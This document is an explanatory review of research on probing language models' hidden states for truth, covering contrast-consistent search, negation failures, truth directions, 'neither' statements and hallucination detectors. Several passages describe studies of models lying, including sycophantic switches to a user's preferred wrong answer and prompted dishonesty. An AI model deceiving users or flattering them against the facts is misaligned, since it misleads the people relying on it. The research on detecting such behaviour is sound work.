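Because a model's answers alone cannot show what information it had, researchers have also tested whether true and false statements can be told apart from its hidden states, usually by training probes on statements whose truth value they know.

### The first truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, including cities, chemical elements and inventions. About half were true. They ran each statement through OPT-6.7B, an open model from Facebook, and trained a small neural network to classify the statements as true or false from the resulting hidden states. They trained the network on five subjects and tested it on the sixth to see whether it had learned something more general than facts about one subject. It did fairly well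 on the sixth.

This method needs labels. Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed one that doesn't, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It uses pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", exactly one of which is true. If a probe gives the two statements scores of p₊ and p₋, CCS looks for the probe that minimises

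(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term pushes the two scores to add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. Scores of 0.95 and 0.05 give a loss of 0.0025, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and scores of 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45. The formula doesn't depend on which statement is true, so CCS doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true". Researchers can always flip the scale, so its accuracy can't fall below 50%.

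CCS often reached more than 80% accuracy, slightly better than the models' own answers. But its accuracy was just 62.1% on GPT-J, the only model Burns and colleagues tested that had the same general design as today's chatbots.

### What else the probes could have found

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested both methods on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Azaria and Mitchell's method worked well on the original statements. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of them, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On the negated statements, five of the six probes did worse than guessing. They retrained the probes on all the original statements plus 550 negated ones about companies, but the probes still did poorly on negated statements about science.

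CCS did no better. It found probes with very low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. Some had learned to detect the word "not". A probe that gives 1 to every negated sentence and 0 to every other has a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues had tried to rule this out by subtracting each group's average hidden state, but on these statements the correction didn't always work.

Levinstein and Herrmann also raise a problem that choosing better statements may not fix. Researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and nearly all of these are also widely believed. A probe that detected whether a statement is widely believed would therefore score just as well as one that detected truth, and it would score better where the researchers' labels repeat a common mistake.

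CCS avoids labels, but other properties besides truth are consistent in the way it requires. For any statement x and any property P,

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

so a probe for "true and widely believed" can be as consistent as a probe for "true".

They leave open the possibility that language models contain a truth signal, since tracking truth may help a network predict tokens. They regard whether a network tracks truth as an empirical question that these probes had failed to answer.

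### Marks and Tegmark's experiment

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tried to answer it with simpler statements and tests of cause as well as correlation. They used three LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each of their main datasets followed a fixed template and covered one subject. For four of them, they also measured how closely truth went along with the probability that the largest model gave to the text:

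| Dataset | Example | True? | Correlation between truth and text probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Baghdad is in China | no | 0.85 |
| Negated cities | The city of Baghdad is not in China | yes | −0.63 |
| Spanish words | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor" | no | 0.95 |
| Negated Spanish words | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe" | yes | −0.89 |

The negative correlations are useful because a probe that only detected probable text would fail on the negated datasets. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model ranks "France" as the most probable country, although it makes the sentence false. Other datasets compared numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") or joined two city statements with "and" or "or". Another dataset, called "likely", consisted of passages with no factual statements, each ending with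 either the model's most probable token or its 100th most probable one.

Marks and Tegmark first used activation patching to find the relevant hidden states. They gave the model two solved examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", saved the hidden states and copied them one at a time into the Chicago run. In the 13-billion-parameter model, copying the states at three places had a large effect on the answer: the name of the city, the end of the statement (including the full stop), and the final token, where the model was about to answer. The states at the end of the statement looked like the best candidates for a truth signal, because they come after the whole statement but before the model's answer.

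Their probe is the difference-of-means probe from the toy example in the first section. If μ₊ is the average state for true statements and μ₋ the average for false ones, then

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

p(x) = σ(θ·x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and x is a hidden state after subtracting the overall average. When they tested a probe on new statements from its own training dataset, they replaced θ·x with θᵀΣ⁻¹x. Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the states vary within each group, and the correction gives less weight to directions that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth. They preferred this probe to logistic regression, the standard method, because logistic regression will tilt away from the truth direction if that helps it avoid interference from some overlapping feature.

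Next they tested whether probes transferred between datasets. In the two larger models, a probe trained only on comparisons of numbers, both "larger than" and "smaller than", classified statements about Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy. Numbers and Spanish vocabulary have little in common except that statements about them can be true or false. Probes trained on "likely", a dataset of probable and improbable text, did worse than guessing on datasets where probable text tends to be false, so the truth probes must detect something besides probability.

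Finally, Marks and Tegmark steered the models. They scaled θ so that adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one from the probe's point of view. Then they added it to the states at the end of false statements about Spanish words and subtracted it for true ones. If D is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", the effect on false statements is

(D for false statements after steering − D for false statements before) ÷ (D for true statements before − D for false statements before)

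An effect of 0 means that steering did nothing. An effect of 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones. Suppose D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and steering raises the −0.6 to 0.59. The effect is then 1.19/1.4, or 0.85. These are some of the actual results for the 13-billion-parameter model:

| Probe trained on | Type of probe | False to true | True to false |
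|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities and negated cities | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| "Likely" text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

A direction learned from statements about cities made the model treat most false statements about Spanish translations as true. This is much better evidence than a probe's accuracy alone, because logistic regression probes classified the translation statements about equally well but had far less influence on the model.

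However, the "likely" direction also had a large effect, even though it is a poor truth probe. Marks and Tegmark think this may be because probable translations are nearly always true, but they list it as an open question. Training a probe on both kinds of number comparison also made it more accurate on Spanish words than training it on "larger than" alone, but reduced the effect of steering false statements towards true from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark accept that their statements are too uncontroversial to distinguish truth from common belief, so this part of Levinstein and Herrmann's objection still stands.

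### Why negation can break a probe

Marks and Tegmark suggest that hidden states may represent both whether a statement is true and something like how closely associated the things it mentions are, as with Beijing and China. The two agree in affirmative sentences but are opposed in negated ones, because a true negated sentence pairs unrelated things.

The numbers below are invented. The coordinate x represents association and y represents truth, and association is three times as strong.

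| Statement | True? | Hidden state (x, y) | Probe trained on the affirmative pair: 6x + 2y | Probe trained on all four: 2y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | (3, 1) | 20 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | no | (−3, −1) | −20 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | (−3, 1) | −16 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | no | (3, −1) | 16 | −2 |

Subtracting the false affirmative state from the true one gives the probe (6, 2), which classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. Most of Levinstein and Herrmann's probes also did worse than guessing on negated statements. When the training data includes all four statements, association cancels out of the averages, which are (0, 1) for true statements and (0, −1) for false ones. The resulting probe classifies all four correctly.

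But a few negated statements are not enough. If the training data contains nine affirmative statements for every negated one, the difference of means is (4.8, 2), and "Paris is not in Japan" still scores −12.4. Levinstein and Herrmann's second training set had a similar imbalance, with 550 negated statements and more than 6,000 others. This may partly explain why adding negations helped them so little.

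### Two directions, and how they change with depth

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) gave a fuller reply in *Truth Is Universal*. They found that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. One direction (y in the toy example) separates true statements from false ones whether or not the sentence is negated, while the separation along the other (x) reverses under negation. If they are right, a probe that fails on negated sentences has mixed the two directions, and the model may still contain a signal that handles negation correctly.

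Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that a probe's results depend on the layer it is trained on. They trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, focusing mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. By layer 4, probes trained on affirmative city statements were almost perfect on other affirmative city statements. But from layer 4 to layer 10, their AUROC on negated city statements was close to 0, meaning that they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time.

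At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about a third. By the middle of the network, the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional subspace as a stage in the model's processing. Marks and Tegmark had noticed the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. They compared the direction separating true from false statements about cities with the direction separating true from false negations of those statements. The two directions were opposite in early layers, at right angles later, and finally the same.

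These models apparently compute something like association first and then combine it with the word "not" to get something closer to truth, which is more than looking up which words go together. But near-perfect accuracy on affirmative statements is weak evidence of a truth signal, because association alone can produce it.

### Harder statements and explicit instructions

Truth probes also work less well as statements get more complicated. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Bao and colleagues compared several types of probe and found that truth directions transferred well between simple logical variations of a statement but less well to question-answering tests. Those tests differ from simple statements in many ways, so Poulis and colleagues varied the difficulty while keeping the facts the same. One of their statements was "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens,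 Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund."

A probe trained on five-city statements had an AUROC of 0.82 on other five-city statements. A probe trained on two-city statements, which a model can verify without really counting, had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city ones. Similarly, in arithmetic, true and false sums with one operation separated well in later layers, while those with two or three operations were increasingly mixed together.

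Poulis and colleagues did not measure whether the models themselves could judge these statements correctly. If an 8-billion-parameter model can't do the calculation in one pass, we have no reason to expect its hidden states to contain the answer. The harder statements were also longer, which may have affected the probes.

The truth directions for simple facts also changed when the prompt began "Is the following correct?", and were almost at right angles to the ones found without an instruction. Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions. Probes trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to simple facts when there was no instruction, but their average AUROC was 0.96 when there was one. Asking for an evaluation therefore changes the signal, and may cause the model to do some evaluation that it wouldn't otherwise do.

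### Statements that are neither true nor false

All these probes divide statements into true and false, but a model may have no information about a statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 open models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some contained invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". The researchers labelled these statements "neither" because no model can have learned where Staakess is.

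Marks and Tegmark's probe and one from Bürger and colleagues both confidently classified many of the invented statements as true or false, even after being given a way to abstain when the evidence was unclear. In those cases, someone using the probe to catch hallucinations would have no warning that the model had no information about the subject.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object to two other common practices. One is labeling statements by what researchers know, since a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no basis for treating "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false. The other is reading only the last token, as most probes do, although the truth signal may be stronger elsewhere. Their method, sAwMIL, examines every token in a statement and selects the most informative ones from the part that makes it true or false, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". It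 then trains separate classifiers for "true", "false" and "neither" and combines them. sAwMIL transferred to new subjects better than the two-way probes did.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that truth and falsehood are not opposite ends of one axis, because the directions their method found for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites. This evidence is less convincing, because classifiers can produce that result even when truth and falsehood are exact opposites. For example, they are exact opposites if the average true state is (1, 0), the average false state is (−1, 0) and the average "neither" state is (0, 2). But a difference-of-means classifier that separates true statements from the other two groups has the direction (1.5, −1), and one that separates false statements from the other two has the direction (−1.5, −1). Their cosine similarity is only −0.38, whereas exact opposites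 would have −1, because both directions also have to point away from the "neither" group. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used a different type of classifier, but its directions also had to point away from that group.

The evidence for a distinct "neither" signal is better, although the signal may reflect the strangeness of the invented names. The paper acknowledges that statements about real but unknown things would be a better test.

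### General and specific truth directions

By 2025, studies had found evidence both that truth probes transfer widely and that they don't. Junteng Liu and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy dropped by about 25% when they tested single-dataset probes on other tasks, but that a probe trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both findings are right because a model contains many truth directions, some of which apply to every kind of truth, some to several kinds and some to only one.

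Ying and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statement: true by definition, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. They then tested two kinds of lying. In the first, the model answered a science or maths question, then saw the same question from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a sycophantic lie. In the second, they prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest, and counted a true statement as a lie because it broke the expectation of dishonesty.

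The probes trained on ordinary statements had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both the pretended dishonesty and sycophancy tests, little better than guessing. The labels for pretended dishonesty are reversed, so a probe that detected literal truth regardless of context should have scored close to 0, and a probe that detected whether the model was following its instructions should have scored close to 1. A score of 0.55 suggests that the prompt disrupted the signal. The sycophancy result is weaker evidence against a truth signal, because the label depends on whether the model changed its answer, and the original answer may have been wrong.

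A single probe trained on all the datasets performed well on each, so general directions exist even if training on one kind of statement doesn't find them. Ying and colleagues extracted several of these general directions and removed them from the hidden states. They still found directions that classified one kind of truth accurately but were nearly useless for the rest.

Probes trained on factual, logical and fictional statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the 70-billion-parameter base model, but only 0.62 in the chat model made from it. The later training seems to have moved the signal for sycophancy away from the signal for ordinary truth, which may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models.

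Ying and colleagues then tested whether the directions affect how a model answers ordinary questions. They steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and compared the log-probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along the specific directions raised the difference by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by only 1.05. Steering along the general direction lowered the difference by 0.07. The specific directions had the most effect where the model already strongly favoured the right answer and hardly any where it favoured the wrong one, so they increased its confidence in correct answers without correcting its mistakes.

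Ying and colleagues suggest two reasons why a general truth direction could exist without appearing to help the model answer. A probe may build the general direction by adding together several specific ones, while the model itself uses only the specific ones. Alternatively, their test may have been biased towards the specific directions, because all the questions were factual and the general direction also reflected sycophancy.

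Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad ran a similar test. They steered models just before the end of sentences such as "The city of Riga is in" and compared the effect on the correct ending with the effect on a random one. The two effects differed by 0.44 standard deviations when they steered along sAwMIL's "true" direction, and by 0.16 with Marks and Tegmark's probe. But this measure ignores whether the correct ending became more or less likely. Since the alternative was random text, the test also doesn't show that steering affects the right country differently from a plausible wrong one.

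### Answers the model writes itself

A signal that separates true from false statements supplied to a model might not help catch the model's own mistakes, since the model may represent its own wrong answers as plausible. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on answers that models had generated and found that information about correctness was concentrated at the tokens of the exact answer. If a model writes "The capital of Namibia is Windhoek, which lies in the centre of the country", the probe works best at "Windhoek", not at the end of the sentence. But the probes often failed to transfer between tasks. On some questions, a model kept giving a wrong answer even though the probe could pick out the right one.

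Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues (2025) call this "hidden knowledge" in *Inside-Out* and propose a way to measure it. For each question, they collect correct and incorrect answers and calculate K, the AUROC for that question alone.

Suppose a question has two correct answers (such as two spellings of a name) and three incorrect ones, which makes six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. K is the share of pairs ranked correctly. If the model's output probabilities rank three pairs correctly and a probe on its hidden states ranks five correctly, K is 0.50 for the outputs and 0.83 for the hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues count the difference as hidden knowledge. In three open models, K averaged 40% higher in relative terms for the hidden states than for the outputs. In some cases a probe ranked a correct answer above all the incorrect ones, although the model never produced that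 answer in 1,000 attempts.

The probe's advantage fits Davidson and colleagues' finding that models can recognise facts they cannot produce. The probe only had to rank candidates that researchers supplied, so this doesn't mean that the model had the answer ready but didn't output it. The probe also learned from labelled examples, which may explain some of its advantage.

Kevin Liu and colleagues (2023) examined disagreements between probes and model outputs in *Cognitive Dissonance*. In many cases, the probe was more accurate only because it was better calibrated on questions where the model was uncertain, not because it gave confident correct answers more often. Some researchers had instead taken a probe's greater accuracy as a sign that a model's output contradicts what it represents internally, which would be a kind of lying. In other cases, the probe and the output were each better on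 different questions, and combining them was more accurate than using either alone.

### Separating a judgement from the way a model expresses it

Disagreement can also arise because a model evaluates an answer correctly but then fails to follow the instructions for reporting it. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions on maths, science and general knowledge, then asked "Is the proposed answer correct? Answer Yes or No." A difference-of-means probe trained on the hidden state just before the verdict had an AUROC of about 0.82.

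They then changed the question to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", or reversed the answer code so that "No" meant correct. The proposed answer stayed the same, but both the model's verdicts and the probe's scores became much less reliable.

To correct for this, Jang and colleagues took the hidden states for the same answer under two different instructions and subtracted one from the other. Since only the instruction had changed, the difference should reflect the instruction. They did this for many answers, found the directions that kept recurring (typically about eight) and placed them in the columns of a matrix E. If w is the original probe's direction, the corrected direction is

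w′ = (I − EEᵀ)w

which removes the part of w that lies along those directions. In the toy example about Paris, if the recurring direction was x, the correction would turn (6, 2) into (0, 2). Here are the AUROCs for four instructions that Jang and colleagues did not use to find E:

| Instruction | Original probe | Corrected probe | Probe trained on this instruction | Model's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
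| Question negated | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 | 0.665 |
| "0" stands for correct | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.769 |
| "False" stands for correct | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 | 0.593 |
| "No" stands for correct | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 | 0.617 |

The corrected probe finds nearly everything that a probe trained on the new instruction finds. Only the step of finding E is label-free, because the original probe still needed labelled answers. A method that used labels from two response formats worked about as well.

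Halfway through the network, the original probe scored about the same under the ordinary, reversed and negated instructions (between 0.781 and 0.786). Nine-tenths of the way through, it scored 0.813 under the ordinary instruction and less than 0.65 under the other two. A probe can therefore read the judgement before the model computes how to express it. The self-verification experiments in the previous section relied on the models' stated verdicts, so they may have underestimated what the models could detect.

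The judgement also seems to depend partly on the model being asked for it. A probe trained at the end of the proposed answer, before any question about correctness, had an AUROC of 0.741, while a new probe trained after the question had 0.812. When Jang and colleagues applied the earlier probe after the question, it scored only 0.703, so the improvement came from information in other directions. A probe trained on a model's own answers worked almost as well on another model's answers, so it apparently reads an evaluation of the proposed answer that doesn't depend on a record of how the model produced it.

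Steering along the probe's direction moved the verdict towards "correct". To test whether steering merely made certain words more likely, Jang and colleagues compared two answer codes, one in which the letter A meant "correct" and one in which B did. One unit of steering shifted the scores towards the letter for "correct" by 1.30 when that letter was A and by 0.46 when it was B. If the effects add up, the judgement contributes about 0.88 to each shift, and a bias towards the letter A adds about 0.42 in the first case and subtracts it in the second.

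### Does a readable signal amount to a check?

The steering experiments show that models can use these signals when prompted for a verdict. Marks and Tegmark's prompts ended with "This statement is:", and Jang and colleagues asked whether an answer was correct. A model that uses its truth signal to respond to such a prompt is, in a reasonable sense, checking a claim, because it evaluates the claim and its verdict depends on the result.

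The evidence that models use their truth signal to check answers to ordinary questions is much weaker. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, steering barely changed the odds of a right answer over a wrong one, and it had almost no effect where the model was mistaken, which is where a check would matter most. Hidden knowledge also suggests that models do not routinely filter their answers this way, because if they did, a probe that read the same signal should have little advantage over the output. Better calibration and the probe's training explain some of that advantage, but probably not the cases in which the model failed in 1,000 attempts to produce an answer that the probe ranked first.

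These experiments also have not found a truth-checking component separate from the process that produces answers. Jang and colleagues separate a judgement from its expression, but not from that process, and they say that their result does not break the model's computation down into mechanisms. Ying and colleagues erased truth directions from hidden states to see what other probes could still find, but a direct test would be to ablate the signal while the model runs.

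Alternatively, the signal may reflect whether the model recalled a fact, which is easy to confuse with truth because successful recall usually produces a true answer.

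## Correct answers and errors that come from the same recall process

If a language model strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago, the association helps it complete a sentence about where he taught law, but may mislead it about where he was born. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, use a version of this example to argue that hidden states reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, and not whether what it recalls is true. (In their version, the true sentence says that Obama studied in Chicago. He taught there but studied elsewhere, so they made the kind of mistake they were describing.)

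If a model says Obama was born in Chicago, some researchers call the error an associated hallucination, because the model got it from real associations with Obama. "Tokyo" would be an unassociated hallucination, because nothing about Obama points to it. These researchers predicted that a detector based on hidden states would catch errors like "Tokyo" and miss errors like "Chicago". If they are right, a truth probe could do well only because most of the errors in its test set are like "Tokyo".

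### How a model recalls a fact

The prediction builds on work by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 and GPT-J, with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, on about 1,200 prompts each that the model completed correctly. For a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by", they found three steps:

1. Early MLP layers add information about the subject to the hidden state at its last token ("Music").
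2. Attention carries the relation ("is owned by") to the final token of the prompt, where the model will choose its answer.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads at the final token extract the attribute that fits the relation ("Apple") from the subject's hidden state.

To see what the first step adds, Geva and colleagues converted the subject's hidden state into token scores, as the model does after its last layer. The top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a typical subject were distinctive words from Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject.

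Evidence for the other two steps came from blocking attention. Blocking the final token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words reduced that probability by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the final token before information about the subject. The extraction in the third step occurred in about 70% of predictions.

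None of these steps compares the extracted attribute with anything else. The hidden state for "Obama" may well contain both Honolulu and Chicago, and if the third step extracts Chicago, the model gives a wrong answer through the same process that would have produced the right one. Geva and colleagues analysed only correct answers, so their results don't show whether errors arise this way.

### Sorting errors by their dependence on the subject

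Cheang and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 with 12,293 queries, each about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, such as "The name of the father of Joe Biden is". None of the queries were about birthplaces, so the Obama example is only an illustration.

They ran each prompt normally, then again while blocking attention from the subject's tokens. If P and Q are the model's probabilities for the next token in the two runs, the Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much they differ:

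M = (P + Q)/2

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common. For example, suppose a model gives "John" a probability of 0.8 as the name of someone's father, "William" 0.1 and all other names together 0.1. Blocking the subject changes these to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Treating the other names as a single option, the divergence is 0.45, so the answer depended heavily on the subject. If the probabilities only changed from 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the divergence would be 0.015, and the model would be making much the same guess for anybody.

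The threshold was the average divergence among the model's correct answers. Cheang and colleagues labelled errors above it as associated and errors below it as unassociated:

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

They did not apply the threshold to the correct answers, some of which must fall below the average for correct answers. An "unassociated" error may therefore depend on its subject as much as some correct answers do.

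### Where the two kinds of error differ

Associated errors resembled correct answers at each stage of recall. In LLaMA, the subject's hidden-state vector was on average about 99% as long for associated errors as for correct answers. For unassociated errors, it was about 96% as long in the first layer, and the gap widened in the middle layers. Attention also carried about as much information from the subject to the final token for associated errors as for correct answers, but much less for unassociated errors.

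By layer 25, the final-token states for different prompts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors, compared with 0.5 for unassociated errors. In the unassociated cases, little information about the subject had reached the final token, so prompts with the same wording produced similar states. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) illustrates what is missing. It compared hidden states for real and fictional people and found "alternating current" for Tesla and "radioactivity" for Curie, but only fragments of the names themselves for the fictional people.

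Associated errors are also more common for well-known people. Cheang and colleagues estimated each subject's popularity from monthly Wikipedia page views. For the least popular subjects, 94% of LLaMA's responses were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most popular subjects, associated errors rose to 14%. A model needs to have learned something about a person before it can confuse one fact about them with another. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), on a family of Polish models, similarly reports that models recognise a name long before they have reliable facts about it.

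### Detecting errors and training models to refuse

Next, Cheang and colleagues tested how well various detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers. They trained the probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, and tested them on 200 of each. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA:

| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 |
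| Probe on attention from the final token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the final token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The best probe for Mistral had an AUROC of 0.63 on associated errors and 0.92 on unassociated ones. Asking the same question five times and measuring how well the answers agreed did no better, with AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.84 for LLaMA. A model that confuses two facts about a famous person tends to repeat the mistake every time, so its answers agree even though they are wrong.

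They also trained LLaMA to refuse questions it had got wrong and keep its original answers to those it had got right. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions that had led to such errors. But it refused only 28% of questions that had led to associated errors, about the same rate as for questions it had answered correctly (29.5%). Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate to just 33% for new questions that had led to associated errors. Refusal training apparently works only when the errors share a pattern, and the associated errors had too little in common.

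### Why the mix of errors matters

AUROC is an average over pairs of one correct answer and one error, so a detector's overall score depends on which errors are in the test:

overall AUROC = (share of associated errors × AUROC on associated errors) + (share of unassociated errors × AUROC on unassociated errors)

Suppose one detector scores 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on unassociated ones. Its overall score would vary as follows:

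| Share of errors that are associated | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.92 |
| 16% (LLaMA's actual share) | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.71 |

The detector is the same in every row, but it would look excellent if tested on obscure people and mediocre if tested mainly on LLaMA's associated errors. In practice a single detector may do worse, because Cheang and colleagues trained separate probes to get the 0.69 and 0.93. When they trained on a mixture of errors, the AUROC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

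*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 for linear probes on four benchmarks. Without a breakdown by type of error, we can't tell from these overall scores whether the probes would catch a mistake about a well-known subject.

Filtering also increases the share of errors that are associated. With a cut-off of 0.5, the LLaMA probes caught 87% of unassociated errors and 60% of associated ones. Of every 100 errors LLaMA made, 16 were associated. The probes would miss about 6 of these and about 11 of the 84 unassociated errors, so associated errors would make up more than a third of those left after filtering.

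### Do the labels build in the result?

Cheang and colleagues defined unassociated errors as those where blocking attention to the subject changes little, so their finding that little information flows from the subject in those cases is close to circular. They selected associated errors because they resemble correct answers in one respect, so some resemblance in other respects is unsurprising.

However, the researchers also intervened at other points. Altering the subject's hidden states in early layers, before attention carries them forward, changed the output a lot for correct answers and associated errors but less for unassociated errors. Altering the final token's state in later layers produced the same pattern. These tests are only partly independent of the labels, because all three intervention points lie on the same path. The link with popularity is better evidence, since page views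 are measured outside the model. The labelling rule also did not guarantee that a trained probe would perform poorly on associated errors.

The rule may even have made associated errors easier to detect. Suppose half of the correct answers fall below the threshold, and the associated errors, which all fall above it, are distributed like the other half. A probe that measured only dependence on the subject, and treated strong dependence as a sign of error, would rank every associated error above the lower half of the correct answers. It would rank errors above the upper half of the correct answers half the time, giving an AUROC of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The best score of 0.69 is therefore weak evidence of a truth signal. But the attention probe should have measured this dependence most directly, and it scored only 0.58, so the effect may have been small.

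The paper's original conclusion, that hidden states encode only patterns of recall and not truth, is too strong. A probe trained on 2,000 examples may miss a signal that a larger training set would reveal, especially if associated errors are as varied as Cheang and colleagues say. Their analysis of recall also stops at the final token of the prompt, where the model selects its answer. Orgad and colleagues had found the most information about correctness at the answer's tokens, which a model processes only after generating them. In the version published in July 2026, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) say more cautiously that hidden states "primarily" reflect recall. Even this claim is based on tests of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, four kinds of fact and one-line prompts.

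### Evidence from other models

Researchers can avoid the labelling problem by creating the misleading associations themselves. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer. They used a person's surname to determine an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise chose the attribute at random. They then trained small models on descriptions of some of these people.

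As ρ increased, every type of detector the researchers tested got worse, including linear probes on hidden states. Training models to refuse questions about unknown people also worked less well, and models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million. The researchers controlled the strength of the association before training, so the way they sorted the errors can't explain the result. But these errors differ slightly from Cheang and colleagues' associated errors, because the model may know nothing about the person and guess from the surname, as someone might guess that a person called Ivankov was born in Russia.

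Wang and colleagues also tested two larger models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, on real factual questions. They measured association by how often the names in the question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. If one name appears in 100 articles, the other in 50, and both in 30, the score is 30/(100 + 50 − 30), or 0.25. In the 20% of cases with the highest scores, most detectors did barely better than guessing. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, they could measure only stated confidence and consistency, and both rose with the strength of association. These results suggest that the problem also affects larger models, although co-occurrence is only a rough measure of what misled a model.

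In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar attention-blocking experiment on 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including two reasoning models. But they sorted answers by whether blocking attention to the question's key words changed a hallucination probe's prediction. The answers for which it did were more often correct and concerned better-known subjects. For the other answers, the prediction usually stayed the same even when they removed the question entirely. Unless the answer repeats the question, a prediction made without the question can't depend on whether the answer fits it, so the probe must be detecting something else about the answer.

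A second probe used the hidden states to tell the two groups apart, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.93 in three of the models. This supports the idea that hidden states contain information about how a model reached its answer. Luo and colleagues did not test associated errors separately, so their results neither confirm nor refute the claim that these errors are especially hard to detect.

Some evidence conflicts with this. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that change between attempts from errors that persist. Methods based on internal states detected the persistent errors better. Associated errors should mostly persist, so one might have expected the opposite. But errors can persist for other reasons, and the two classifications may overlap only partly.

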